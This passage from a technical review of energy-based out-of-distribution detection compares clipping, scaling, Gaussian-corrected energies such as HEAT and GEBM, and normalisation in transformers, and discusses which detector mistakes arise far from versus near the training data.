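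The gain on CIFAR-10 was small, from 35.6% to 32.9%, and newer tests show a loss. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that clipping raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 48.2% to 51.1%. They also sorted each image's features by size and compared the averages. Unfamiliar images had stronger top features than familiar ones with ImageNet, as Sun and colleagues had seen, but weaker ones with CIFAR-10. Clipping on CIFAR-10 therefore mainly reduces the features of familiar images.

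*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which clipping worsened the average error of all nine scores it was combined with, on both VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. That study clipped an earlier layer, before the last max pooling, so it is not an exact test of the original method.

### Scaling instead of clipping

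Several later methods multiply the features by a factor that differs between inputs. They start from the ratio

r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the largest features)

where "largest" means above some percentile. The ratio is high when many features share the activity and low when a few dominate. SCALE multiplies every feature by exp r. ASH-S does the same to the largest features and sets the rest to zero. LTS, by Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies the logits by r² and leaves the features alone.

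None of these methods bounds the energy from below. Multiplying all the features by α leaves r unchanged, so the logits still grow with distance. SCALE makes them grow faster, because it multiplies every slope by exp r, which is at least 2.72 since r is at least 1 after a ReLU. In the small network, this lowers the energy at (10, 0) from −20 to about −54.

Yet scaling often beats clipping on photographs. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared many such methods on ten ImageNet networks and one CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted:

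| Score | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Average of ten ImageNet networks | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 64.9% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 40.4% |
| ReAct | 50.7% | 70.8% | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| ASH-S | 40.2% | 99.1% | 81.3% | 45.0% |
| SCALE | 39.0% | 72.9% | 70.4% | 44.1% |
| LTS | 39.4% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 48.6% |
| Anti-coherence | 38.7% | 63.2% | 52.8% | 40.7% |

On the ResNet-50, ReAct is the only repair in the table that bounds the energy, and it performs worst of the five. Good results on these benchmarks therefore don't show how a score behaves far from the training data.

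ASH-S fails on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, because the network's final features can be negative, so positive and negative values cancel in the ratio. For the features 3, 1, 2 and 1.5, with only the 3 counted as large, r is 2.5. If the last two are negative, r is 0.17, although the magnitudes are the same. *CORE* (2026) describes ASH as close to chance on vision transformers, but the AUROC in Kim and colleagues' test was 22.9%, which means the ranking was largely reversed. Their own score, anti-coherence, uses absolute values in the ratio and also reduces r when many features count against the predicted class.

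No repair in the table beat the plain energy on CIFAR-10 at the 95% threshold, though anti-coherence had a higher average AUROC (91.6% against 89.6%). How well a repair works also depends on the network. LTS raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted by eight points on the ResNet-18 above, but Djurisic and colleagues found that it cut the share from 26.6% to 12.1% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

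### Replacing the features with a fixed profile

Guglielmo and Masana's method, ranked activation shift, discards the original magnitudes of an input's features. It sorts the features of each training image and averages them rank by rank to get a fixed profile. For a new input, it replaces the largest feature with the profile's largest value, the second largest with the second largest value, and so on. The classifier then computes the logits and the energy as usual.

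Every input thus ends up with the same set of feature values in some order. There are finitely many orders, so the energy is bounded above and below. In a network without offsets, multiplying an input by α doesn't change the order of its features, so the energy stays the same. An unfamiliar photograph multiplied by 255 would have the same energy as the original. This removes the advantage that scaling gives to distant inputs but doesn't penalise distance, so noise that looks familiar at the normal scale still looks familiar at every other scale.

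The method cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 50.5% to 40.9% on a ResNet-50 and from 88.5% to 55.2% on ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 48.2% to 40.2%, but the average AUROC hardly changed, and the AUROC on house numbers fell by 3 points. Most of the improvement came from energies varying less within the familiar and unfamiliar groups. On CIFAR-10, the average energies of the two groups moved closer together, from 3.1 apart to 2.0, but the standard deviation for familiar images fell from 1.51 to 0.84, so fewer of them had energies in the unfamiliar range.

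### Adding a term that rises with distance

To make distant inputs score as unfamiliar, a correction must add a term that grows faster than the energy falls. The energy falls at most linearly along a ray, so a quadratic term is enough, such as the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density.

Suppose one logit f is much larger than the others, so that the energy is close to −f. On the training data f has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Adding the negative log-density of this Gaussian with a weight of 1, and leaving out constants, gives

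E = −f + (f − 5)² / 8

| Logit f | Plain energy | Added term | Corrected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 9 | −9 | 2 | −7 |
| 13 | −13 | 8 | −5 |
| 21 | −21 | 32 | 11 |
| 50 | −50 | 253 | 203 |

The corrected energy falls until f = 9 and returns to its value at the training mean only at f = 13. Inputs with f between the training mean and 13 therefore score as more familiar than a typical training input. Suppose the network has no offsets and an input with f = 5 moves outwards along its ray. The correction makes the input look less familiar than it did at the start only once it is more than 2.6 times as far from the origin.

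For a mean μ, a variance σ² and a weight γ, the energy is lowest at μ + σ²/γ. At μ + 2σ²/γ, it is back to its value at μ. A larger weight moves both points closer to μ. It also makes the score depend less on the classifier and more on how well a Gaussian describes the training data.

### A Gaussian mixture with a learned correction

HEAT, by Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses Gaussians over the last features, z, instead of over a logit. Each class has a mean μ_c, and all classes share a covariance matrix Σ:

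E_G(z) = −log Σ_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

where the sum runs over the classes. This energy is low near any class mean and rises quadratically away from all of them. Real features don't form perfect Gaussian clusters, so HEAT adds a residual energy, computed by a small six-layer network.

Training the residual uses only familiar data. Each training step draws artificial features from the Gaussian mixture and moves them towards lower values of the current total energy, adding random noise to each move. It then adjusts the residual to lower the energy of real features and raise that of the artificial ones. The total energy therefore rises wherever the model produces features that the data don't contain. A penalty on the squared residual keeps the residual small, so the Gaussians still determine the overall shape of the energy.

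HEAT builds three corrected energies in this way. One starts from the ordinary energy of the logits. The others start from Gaussian mixtures, over the average of each feature across the image and over its standard deviation across the image. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted by each energy, without and with its residual:

| Energy | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
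|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 32.6% | 31.0% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| Gaussians over averages | 35.1% | 31.5% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Gaussians over standard deviations | 32.7% | 30.7% | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| All three combined | – | 23.5% | – | 63.9% |

Combining the energies helped more than the residuals did on CIFAR-10, because the energies fail on different images. The logit energy accepted 30.7% of textures and 48.4% of CIFAR-100 images, while the Gaussians over averages accepted 13.1% and 52.6%. But the logit energy contributed little to the combination. The two Gaussian energies alone reached 25.6% on CIFAR-10 and 64.3% on CIFAR-100.

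On ImageNet, HEAT accepted an average of 34.4% of unfamiliar images across four kinds of photographs, slightly more than ReAct's 31.4%. On textures, however, HEAT accepted far fewer, 5.9% compared with ReAct's 47.3%.

HEAT's behaviour far from the training data depends on how it combines the energies E_k:

E = (1/β) log Σ_k exp(βE_k)

For their main results, Lafon and colleagues set β to 0, which means adding the energies. A negative β gives the lowest energy the most influence, and they report better results with β = −1. For inputs far from the training data, however, β = −1 could do much worse. If the logit energy is −200 and a Gaussian energy is 5,000, their sum is 4,800 and the detector flags the input. With β = −1, the result is −200 and the detector accepts it.

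Even the sum works only if the Gaussian energies grow with distance, and they don't if the model first divides the features by their length. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Rambour and Thome, 2024) describes a simpler model that does this, with one Gaussian mixture and one residual. In a network without offsets, the divided features are the same at αx as at x, so the Gaussian energy is constant along the ray. HEAT's formula doesn't include this division, but its results for the uncorrected Gaussians over averages are identical to those of SSD, a detector that does divide, so HEAT may divide too. If it does, the sum would fall with the logit energy far from the data.

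The Gaussians do help on the benchmarks' far group, which in these tests consists of images of house numbers and textures. When Lafon and colleagues removed the Gaussians from the simpler model and trained only the residual, using CIFAR-100 as the training data, the share of far images accepted rose from 27.0% to 63.0%. On images similar to the training classes, the model did slightly better without the Gaussians.

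### A correction for graph networks

GEBM, the graph energy-based model of Fuchsgruber and colleagues, applies the same idea to the graph networks whose energies failed on noise. For each class y, it adds a Gaussian term with weight γ to the negative logit:

Ê(x, y) = −f_y(x) − γ log N(f_y(x) | μ_y, Σ_y)

The corrected energy of an item is −log Σ_y exp(−Ê(x, y)). Here the Gaussian is fitted to the logit of class y, as in the worked example. According to the appendix, in the experiments it was instead fitted to the features of the 64-unit last hidden layer, following advice in earlier work against estimating densities from logits.

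GEBM then computes three energies for each item in the graph. The first comes from the item's own features. The second averages the class terms over linked items before summing them, and the third averages the summed energies over linked items. In the experiments, the final score is the sum of the three. Fitting GEBM to a trained network takes less than a second.

The table compares AUROC for the plain energy and GEBM, with HEAT as a further comparison on noise:

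| Dataset | Noise, energy | Noise, HEAT | Noise, GEBM | Left-out classes, energy | Left-out classes, GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 25.7% | 76.0% | 86.4% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 42.6% | 57.3% | 92.4% | 75.2% | 83.6% |
| Coauthor-CS | 28.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 92.8% |

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested GEBM on seven types of anomaly, including three kinds of noise and items with unusual links. They report that it gave the best separation on all but one type, items with few connections to the rest of the graph. On the Amazon Photo dataset, however, a graph version of the Posterior Network detected left-out classes better than GEBM, with an AUROC of 87.3%.

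The Gaussian term accounts for the improvement on noise. In an ablation, removing it lowered GEBM's AUROC on normally distributed noise from 89.8% to 1.4%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The corrected energy of an item's own features reached 99.7% alone. The two energies that average over the graph reached only about 62% each, probably because averaging spreads the effect of the noise to unaltered neighbours.

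These figures come from one type of graph network, the GCN. On two others, GIN and GraphSAGE, GEBM's AUROC on normal noise was only 53.6% and 54.7%. This is better than the plain energy's 42% to 43% but close to chance, so the correction does not guarantee good detection at the distances in these tests.

### Does the corrected energy define a density?

Fuchsgruber and colleagues also make the stronger claim (Theorem 4.2) that the corrected energy has a finite normaliser for any piecewise affine classifier, whereas the plain energy's normaliser is almost always infinite. Their proof replaces the quadratic term with a simpler one that grows in every direction of input space. But the original term depends on the input only through the logits or features, which do not change along some directions, as in the Posterior Network.

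A classifier with two inputs shows the problem. Suppose the logit of one class is f = x1, which doesn't depend on x2. That class's contribution to the density is a bell-shaped curve in x1, repeated unchanged for every value of x2. The area under the curve is finite, but there are infinitely many copies, so the integral over the plane is infinite. The other classes' contributions are positive, so they can't reduce the integral.

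The networks in the GEBM experiments have between 384 and 8,415 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units. Without the graph, the affine map into that layer therefore ignores at least 320 independent input directions, which lie in its null space. Moving along these directions leaves the corrected energy unchanged, so the normaliser is infinite for all of these networks.

The appendix discusses the null space in a version of the theorem for features, but treats it as negligible because it has zero volume. However, the region within a fixed distance of the null space has infinite volume, just as a strip of constant width around a line in a plane has infinite area. The corrected energy stays below some fixed value throughout that region, so the integral diverges as it did for the plain energy.

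The theorem also fails for the version with a Gaussian on each logit, under mild conditions. The long-run slope of a logit varies continuously with the direction of the ray. If a logit rises in one direction and falls in another, its slope is zero in some direction between them. Along that ray the logit eventually stays constant, so its Gaussian term and its class's contribution to the density do too. The points near the ray again form a tube of infinite volume. The theorem can hold only if no logit has such a direction, which is unlikely for a classifier with many inputs.

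Corollary 4.3 matters more for detection than the theorem. According to the corollary, exp(−E), where E is now the corrected energy, tends to zero along almost every ray. This is very nearly true, because along a typical ray at least one of the 64 features grows without limit, so the quadratic term eventually exceeds the linear growth of the logits. The exceptions are the null space and the cone of directions in which all 64 units switch off. If the units' weight vectors were perpendicular, a random direction would lie in that cone with probability (1/2)^64, or about 5 in 10²⁰.

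Random noise far enough from the origin will therefore almost always get a high corrected energy. But the corollary doesn't give the distance required, and it covers only rays from the origin. An input that differs from a familiar example only along the null space gets the same score as that example.

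## Whether inputs met in practice lie where the energy fails

The corrections in the previous section mostly change the scores of inputs far from the training data, so their value depends on how often a detector receives such inputs. The five views disagree about this. To decide between them, we need to know whether valid inputs can reach the region where the energy fails, whether current networks still have that region, and how many of a detector's mistakes in practice come from it.

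### Images with valid pixel values

The theorem is hard to apply to images because a ray soon leaves the range of valid pixel values. But in the test described earlier, Hein and colleagues clipped scaled noise back into that range, and ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. ACET largely prevented this on three datasets but only halved the share of such images on SVHN.

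The clipped images are valid but strange. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, 8.1, clipping sets 88% of the values to 1 and leaves the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1. About two thirds of the pixels are pure white, and the others are tinted specks. A badly overexposed camera might produce something similar. The ACET networks mostly needed larger factors, so they were probably tested on whiter images than the ordinary networks were. CIFAR-100 gives the fairest comparison because the two median factors were equal, and ACET eliminated the overconfidence there.

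These results concern softmax confidence, and high confidence does not guarantee a low energy. Suppose the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier average 1, which is about what Liang, Hou and colleagues measured. For 95% confidence, the largest logit must exceed the average of the other nine by at least log 19 + log 9, or 5.1, which makes it at least 5.6. The largest logit averaged 5.5 for house numbers and 9.0 for familiar images, so a clipped noise image could reach 95% confidence and still have an energy that a detector would flag. At 99.9% confidence the minimum would be 9.2, about as high as for a typical familiar image, but the test did not include a count of images at that level.

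Deliberate searches do more damage than clipping. When Hein and colleagues used such a search to alter noise images, the AUROC of the ordinary networks was between 0.0% and 3.5%. The networks were almost always more confident on the altered noise than on real images, even though the noise had not been scaled. Without the search, the AUROC on noise was 99.8% for the MNIST network and 82.7% for the CIFAR-10 network. Bounded inputs can therefore defeat the confidence score, but most of these inputs are found only by a deliberate search.

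Faulty equipment could produce some of the inputs on which the energy fails. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces a set of synthetic "unit tests" for ImageNet detectors. These images do not resemble photographs, but each tests for a specific weakness that could matter in use, for example after a camera failure. Surprisingly many detectors did poorly on them, particularly methods that work well on natural test images. Good benchmark results therefore do not guarantee that a detector will flag the images a malfunction produces, even when every pixel value is valid.

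Ordinary photographs can also move some way along a ray and remain valid images. Most image classifiers first subtract an average pixel value, so moving an image away from the network's origin raises its contrast. A low-contrast picture with values between 0.4 and 0.6, around an average of 0.5, can have its contrast raised fivefold before any value leaves the valid range. In the earlier estimate for a network without offsets, scaling images of house numbers by 1.64 was enough to give them the same average largest logit as familiar images. Unfamiliar pictures with high contrast may therefore be harder to detect than those with low contrast.

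Researchers could test how far bounded inputs reach into the region where the energy fails by measuring the energy itself on clipped noise, simulated camera faults, and unfamiliar photographs with gradually increasing contrast.

### Records, sensors and graphs

Many other kinds of data have no natural upper limit. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in two common units, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose a classifier is trained on values in mg/dL, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a hospital sends a normal value in µmol/L, the patient appears to lie about 175 standard deviations above the mean. A logit that rises by only 0.1 per standard deviation then gains 17.5 from this error alone. Ulmer and Cinà proved that one such feature can be enough to make the prediction almost certain.

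The opposite mistake produces a much less extreme input. If the training values are in µmol/L, with a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 44, a value of 1 lies only about two standard deviations below the mean. Theorems about distant inputs don't apply to it, and a detector could easily miss it.

The evidence for such errors comes mostly from constructed examples, not recorded incidents. Ulmer and Cinà simulated a shift in the data by multiplying features, and Elflein deliberately skipped rescaling pixel values. Ziomek and colleagues imagined a robot arm whose control network sets voltages from camera images and receives brighter pixels than any in its training data. They also tested networks on proteins larger than any in the training data, a more natural way for inputs to exceed the training range.

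*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on real medical records, using groups of patients that a hospital could plausibly see but that differed from the training population. Almost all of the methods failed to give convincing results. Ulmer and Cinà connect this failure with the large regions beyond the training data where neural classifiers give high-certainty predictions. That may be part of the cause, but a realistic group of patients doesn't have to lie far from the training data, so these results don't show that distance caused the failure.

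A program can also easily catch extreme single values without a detector by comparing each feature with its range in training. The inputs that pass this check are bounded, but they can still combine individually normal values in unusual ways. Some features, such as diagnosis codes and yes-or-no answers, are bounded from the start, and Ulmer and Cinà point out that arguments about what happens as a feature grows without limit do not cover them.

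Graph data allow a direct comparison between valid and invalid noise. Fuchsgruber and colleagues mostly used datasets whose features are zeros and ones that record which words an item contains. In the test described earlier, they replaced these features with normally distributed noise, which is invalid because it includes negative numbers and fractions. In another test, they drew each feature as 0 or 1 with equal probability. This gives a valid record, but one with about half of the vocabulary, which few real documents contain.

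| Dataset | AUROC of the energy, random zeros and ones | AUROC of the energy, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 58.6% | 25.7% |
| Amazon Photo | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Coauthor-CS | 71.6% | 28.8% |

The energy ranked the altered items in the right direction on all three datasets when their values were valid (random zeros and ones), though only barely on Amazon Photo, and in the wrong direction on all three when the values were invalid (normal noise). In this case, a range check would have caught all of the inputs that reversed the ranking, but none of the valid ones, which the energy separates only weakly. Logs from working systems could be used to measure how often out-of-range values get past such checks in practice.

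### Networks that normalise before the last layer

The region itself may be missing from newer networks. Vision transformers usually apply layer normalisation directly before the last linear layer, and this limits the logits whatever the input. Let h be the list of d numbers that enters the normalisation, with mean m and variance v. The normalisation first computes

u_i = (h_i − m) / √(v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of the u_i add up to dv/(v + ε), which is at most d, so the vector u is never longer than √d. The layer then multiplies each u_i by a learned gain g_i and adds a learned offset. If c_k stands for everything in the logit of class k that does not depend on the input, then

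f_k(x) = Σ_i w_ki g_i u_i + c_k ≤ √d · |w_k ∘ g| + c_k

where w_k ∘ g is the list of products w_ki g_i. The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. With B_k for the right-hand side, the energy of every input satisfies

E(x) ≥ −log Σ_k exp B_k

so it cannot fall without limit. Many recent language models use RMS normalisation, which skips the subtraction of the mean. It also keeps u no longer than √d, so the same bound holds.

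Both transformers tested in *CORE* (2026), ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, have this design. Swin-B also averages the normalised vectors over the image before the last layer, and the average cannot be longer than √d. ResNets have no such limit, because batch normalisation is affine at test time.

The bound is loose enough to allow mistakes. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so √d is 27.7. If every w_k ∘ g has length 1 and the c_k are zero, a largest logit of 10 means that the cosine between u and w_k ∘ g is 0.36. An unfamiliar input with a cosine of 0.5 gets a logit of 13.9 and a lower energy. As with clipped features, bounding the energy from below does not make it rise for distant inputs.

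Normalisation can even stop a detector from flagging an input it would otherwise catch. Suppose we normalise the three hidden units of the small network from the earlier sections before the output layer. At (1, 0) the hidden values 1, 0 and 0 become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the energy is −5.66. The energy is the same at (10, 0) and (10,000, 0), so distance no longer lowers it. But the network barely responds to the point (0.01, −1), where the hidden values are 0.01, 0 and 0. If we ignore ε, these normalise to the same three numbers, so the energy is again −5.66. Without normalisation it was −0.70, high enough for a detector to flag the point. In a real network, offsets would dominate such a weak response before the normalisation, which may be why Kang and colleagues still saw predictions drift towards a constant in networks with layer normalisation.

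The bound on the logits also depends on the weights, which are not fixed in advance. Ziomek and colleagues could therefore prove that outputs can be arbitrarily large despite layer normalisation, because their result covers all weight settings that minimise the training loss, while the bound above applies to one trained network. Their guarantee extends to convolutions and attention if the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. Standard vision transformers do not fully meet this condition, because skip connections carry values past the first normalisation, but the final normalisation still bounds their logits.

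On benchmarks, bounded logits bring no clear advantage. *CORE* tested the energy score on networks with ImageNet as the training data. The score accepted 67.7% of unfamiliar images on a ResNet-50, compared with 60.7% on ViT-B/16 and 44.8% on Swin-B, two transformers with bounded logits. Average AUROC was lower on ViT-B/16 (79.3%) than on the ResNet-50 (82.0%), but higher on Swin-B (84.0%). These networks differ in many other ways, but the transformers' mistakes cannot come from logits that grow without limit.

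The same holds for language models, whose inputs are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary and so cannot be multiplied by 255. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* nevertheless reports very poor detection with a published version of the language model BART that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model had an accuracy of 96.3% on its own test data, Multi-NLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the energy score also accepted 95.0% of the pairs in SNLI, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, a set of questions and possible answers, it accepted 88.3% according to the paper's table, although the text puts the figure above 92%.

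BART may well label SNLI pairs correctly, because the task and the three possible labels are the same as in Multi-NLI, even though the sentences come from image captions. The SNLI result is therefore less alarming than it looks. QNLI is a different task, so accepting its pairs is a clearer mistake.

A direct test of transformers would repeat the scaling search by Hein and colleagues on a trained vision transformer and record the energy at each scale. The bound keeps the energy above some floor, and the test would show whether the energy levels off within the range for familiar inputs or outside it.

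### Mistakes on ordinary inputs

Most reported mistakes involve ordinary values and equipment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 14 classifiers, including residual networks and vision transformers, using ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other object classes. On average across all networks and sets, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy accepted more than 60%.

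A network trained only to tell cars from trucks needs just a few features that separate the two, and a dog may happen to have the ones that indicate a truck. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network trained on cars and trucks gave dogs practically the same confidences as trucks. In another, a ResNet-18 learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to represent the difference between a dog and a cat, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

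To estimate how much of the error lies in the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. Real detectors don't have this access to unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% below the maximum. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. However, an energy score with no access to unfamiliar examples is unlikely to do better.

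Energy scores can also make the opposite error, mistaking familiar images for unfamiliar ones when the images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so the classifier is reasonably unsure which label to choose, even though the images are familiar. When the familiar set consisted only of such photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

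Errors in the benchmarks inflate some of these figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet and found objects from known classes in many of them:

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

As with SSB-hard, the benchmark marks a detector wrong for correctly accepting these images. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the Species images counted as mistakes showed a known class. This penalises better classifiers most, because they recognise known objects even in the background.

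*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that every logit-based score was close to chance on the striped images in Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the stripes often belong to a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, and this weakens the result.

The overall conclusion changes less, because an average acceptance rate above 60% would probably stay above 50% after correcting for images that show known classes. If a detector accepts 50% of Textures, including 95% of the roughly one quarter that shows known classes, it accepts about 35% of the truly unfamiliar images. Correcting Textures would therefore lower an average over the three sets by about 5 points, and the correction for iNaturalist would be tiny. ImageNet-OOD is newer than the inspection, but its makers chose classes that do not overlap with the known ones.

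### Feature directions that the score ignores

Sometimes the features distinguish an unfamiliar image from the training data in ways that don't affect the energy, which depends only on the logits. The last layer computes each logit from the inner product ⟨w_k, h⟩, so any change to the feature vector h at right angles to every weight vector w_k leaves all the logits unchanged. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so h can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits.

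For example, suppose a classifier has two features and two classes with the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the familiar images of class 1 have features near (9, 2). An unfamiliar image with features (9, −2) has the same logits as an image with features (9, 2), which are 9 and −9, and therefore the same energy of −9. Its second feature has the wrong sign for class 1, but no score computed from the logits can distinguish the two images.

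*CORE* turns this observation into a detector. It splits the features of each image into a part along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to them. On familiar images of one class, the remainders tend to point in a common direction. The method estimates that direction from as few as 13 training images per class and scores a new image by the cosine between its remainder and the direction. The final score adds this cosine to the negative energy, after bringing both to a common scale. The table gives the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar sets:

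| Network and training data | Energy | Remainder alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |

On ImageNet, the part of the features that the predicted class's logit leaves out was better than the energy at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-100 it was worse, but adding it to the energy still improved detection. In the near group, Swin-B's AUROC also rose, from 79.1% to 83.1% on SSB-hard and from 84.4% to 90.9% on NINCO. But the AUROC of the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-10 images, which are also close to its training data.

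The paper slightly overstates the case when it calls this remainder invisible to logit-based scores. The remainder is at right angles to the weights of only one class, so it can still change the other logits. ViT-B/16 has more classes than features, so it may have no direction that leaves every logit unchanged. However, the energy closely follows the largest logit, so it responds little to the remainder until another logit comes close to the largest.

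Training can also shrink these directions, leaving less for any score to detect. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite pictures. The classes in such a dataset all look alike in style, so features that describe the style do not help separate them, and training does little to preserve those features. In six of the eight datasets, the network's 2,048 features varied along only about as many directions as there were classes. A detector could accept more than half of the unfamiliar images even when their subject was extremely different from that of the training images.

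The same paper bounds how much the energy can react in such a network. The typical difference between the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images is at most

‖W‖ · δ + η · τ

Here ‖W‖ is the greatest factor by which the last layer's weights can stretch a vector, and δ measures how much the two groups differ along the directions that separate the classes. The second term covers the other directions, where τ limits the size of the features and η limits the last layer's response to them. With ‖W‖ = 1, δ = 0.2, η = 0.05 and τ = 1, the bound is 0.25. If the familiar energies vary by more than 1 from image to image, a shift this small is nearly useless for detection. Yang and colleagues present the bound as a diagnosis rather than a precise estimate. It is not very informative when the two groups clearly differ along the class directions, but the energy should work in that case.

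Their remedy uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on many kinds of images, as a teacher. During training, the new network also learns to reproduce the parts of the teacher's features that do not separate the classes. With a ResNet-50, this cut the share of accepted images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for three feature-based detectors. The teacher accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from new classes within the same domain, so recognising a new domain requires different information from recognising a new class.

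### What a guarantee at great distances leaves unchanged

None of these mistakes would disappear if the energy behaved correctly far from the data. A simple construction makes this exact. Take any ReLU classifier for images with valid pixel values, and subtract the same penalty from all of its logits:

f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) − M Σ_i [max(0, x_i − 1) + max(0, −x_i)]

The result is still a ReLU network. The penalty is zero for every valid image and grows with distance in every direction outside the cube. If M exceeds the absolute value of every entry of V in every linear region, the penalty grows faster than any logit. The energy then rises without limit along every ray, and the normaliser Z is finite.

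The new classifier therefore has the strongest guarantee an energy score could have far from the training data. It also gives every valid image the same energy as before, so its results on every image benchmark are identical. The penalty is in effect a range check built into the network. Such a guarantee does not show how a detector ranks one photograph against another.

Comparisons between real methods fit this result. The table gives AUROC for a distant or noisy set and for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes:

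| Methods compared | Noise, before and after | Similar inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network and ACET | 3.5%, 99.9% | 85.6%, 85.2% |
| Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and CCU | 98.8%, 100.0% | 95.3%, 94.2% |
| Plain energy on CoraML and GEBM | 25.7%, 86.4% | 89.9%, 91.6% |

In the ACET comparison, a search made the noise as misleading as possible, and ACET does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data. CCU does, and GEBM's energy rises along almost every ray. In all three comparisons, detection of inputs similar to the training data changed by less than two points. ProoD also detected such inputs about as well as outlier exposure did.

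Uncertainty about the weights has a similar limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* applied the last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution over weights narrowed, which does not make dogs easier to tell from wolves, and detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary network.

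An extra class for unfamiliar inputs helps only with inputs similar to the examples used to train it. The same paper trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Unbounded features may still cause some mistakes on ordinary photographs, since clipping them with ReAct helped considerably on ImageNet. Clipping helped little or not at all on CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the network and the data.

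Researchers could estimate how many of a detector's mistakes each cause explains. They would take the unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts and record which ones a range check catches, which ones the detector flags after its features are clipped, and which ones it flags only with a score for the directions that the energy ignores. On image benchmarks, the range check would catch none, because every test image has valid pixel values.
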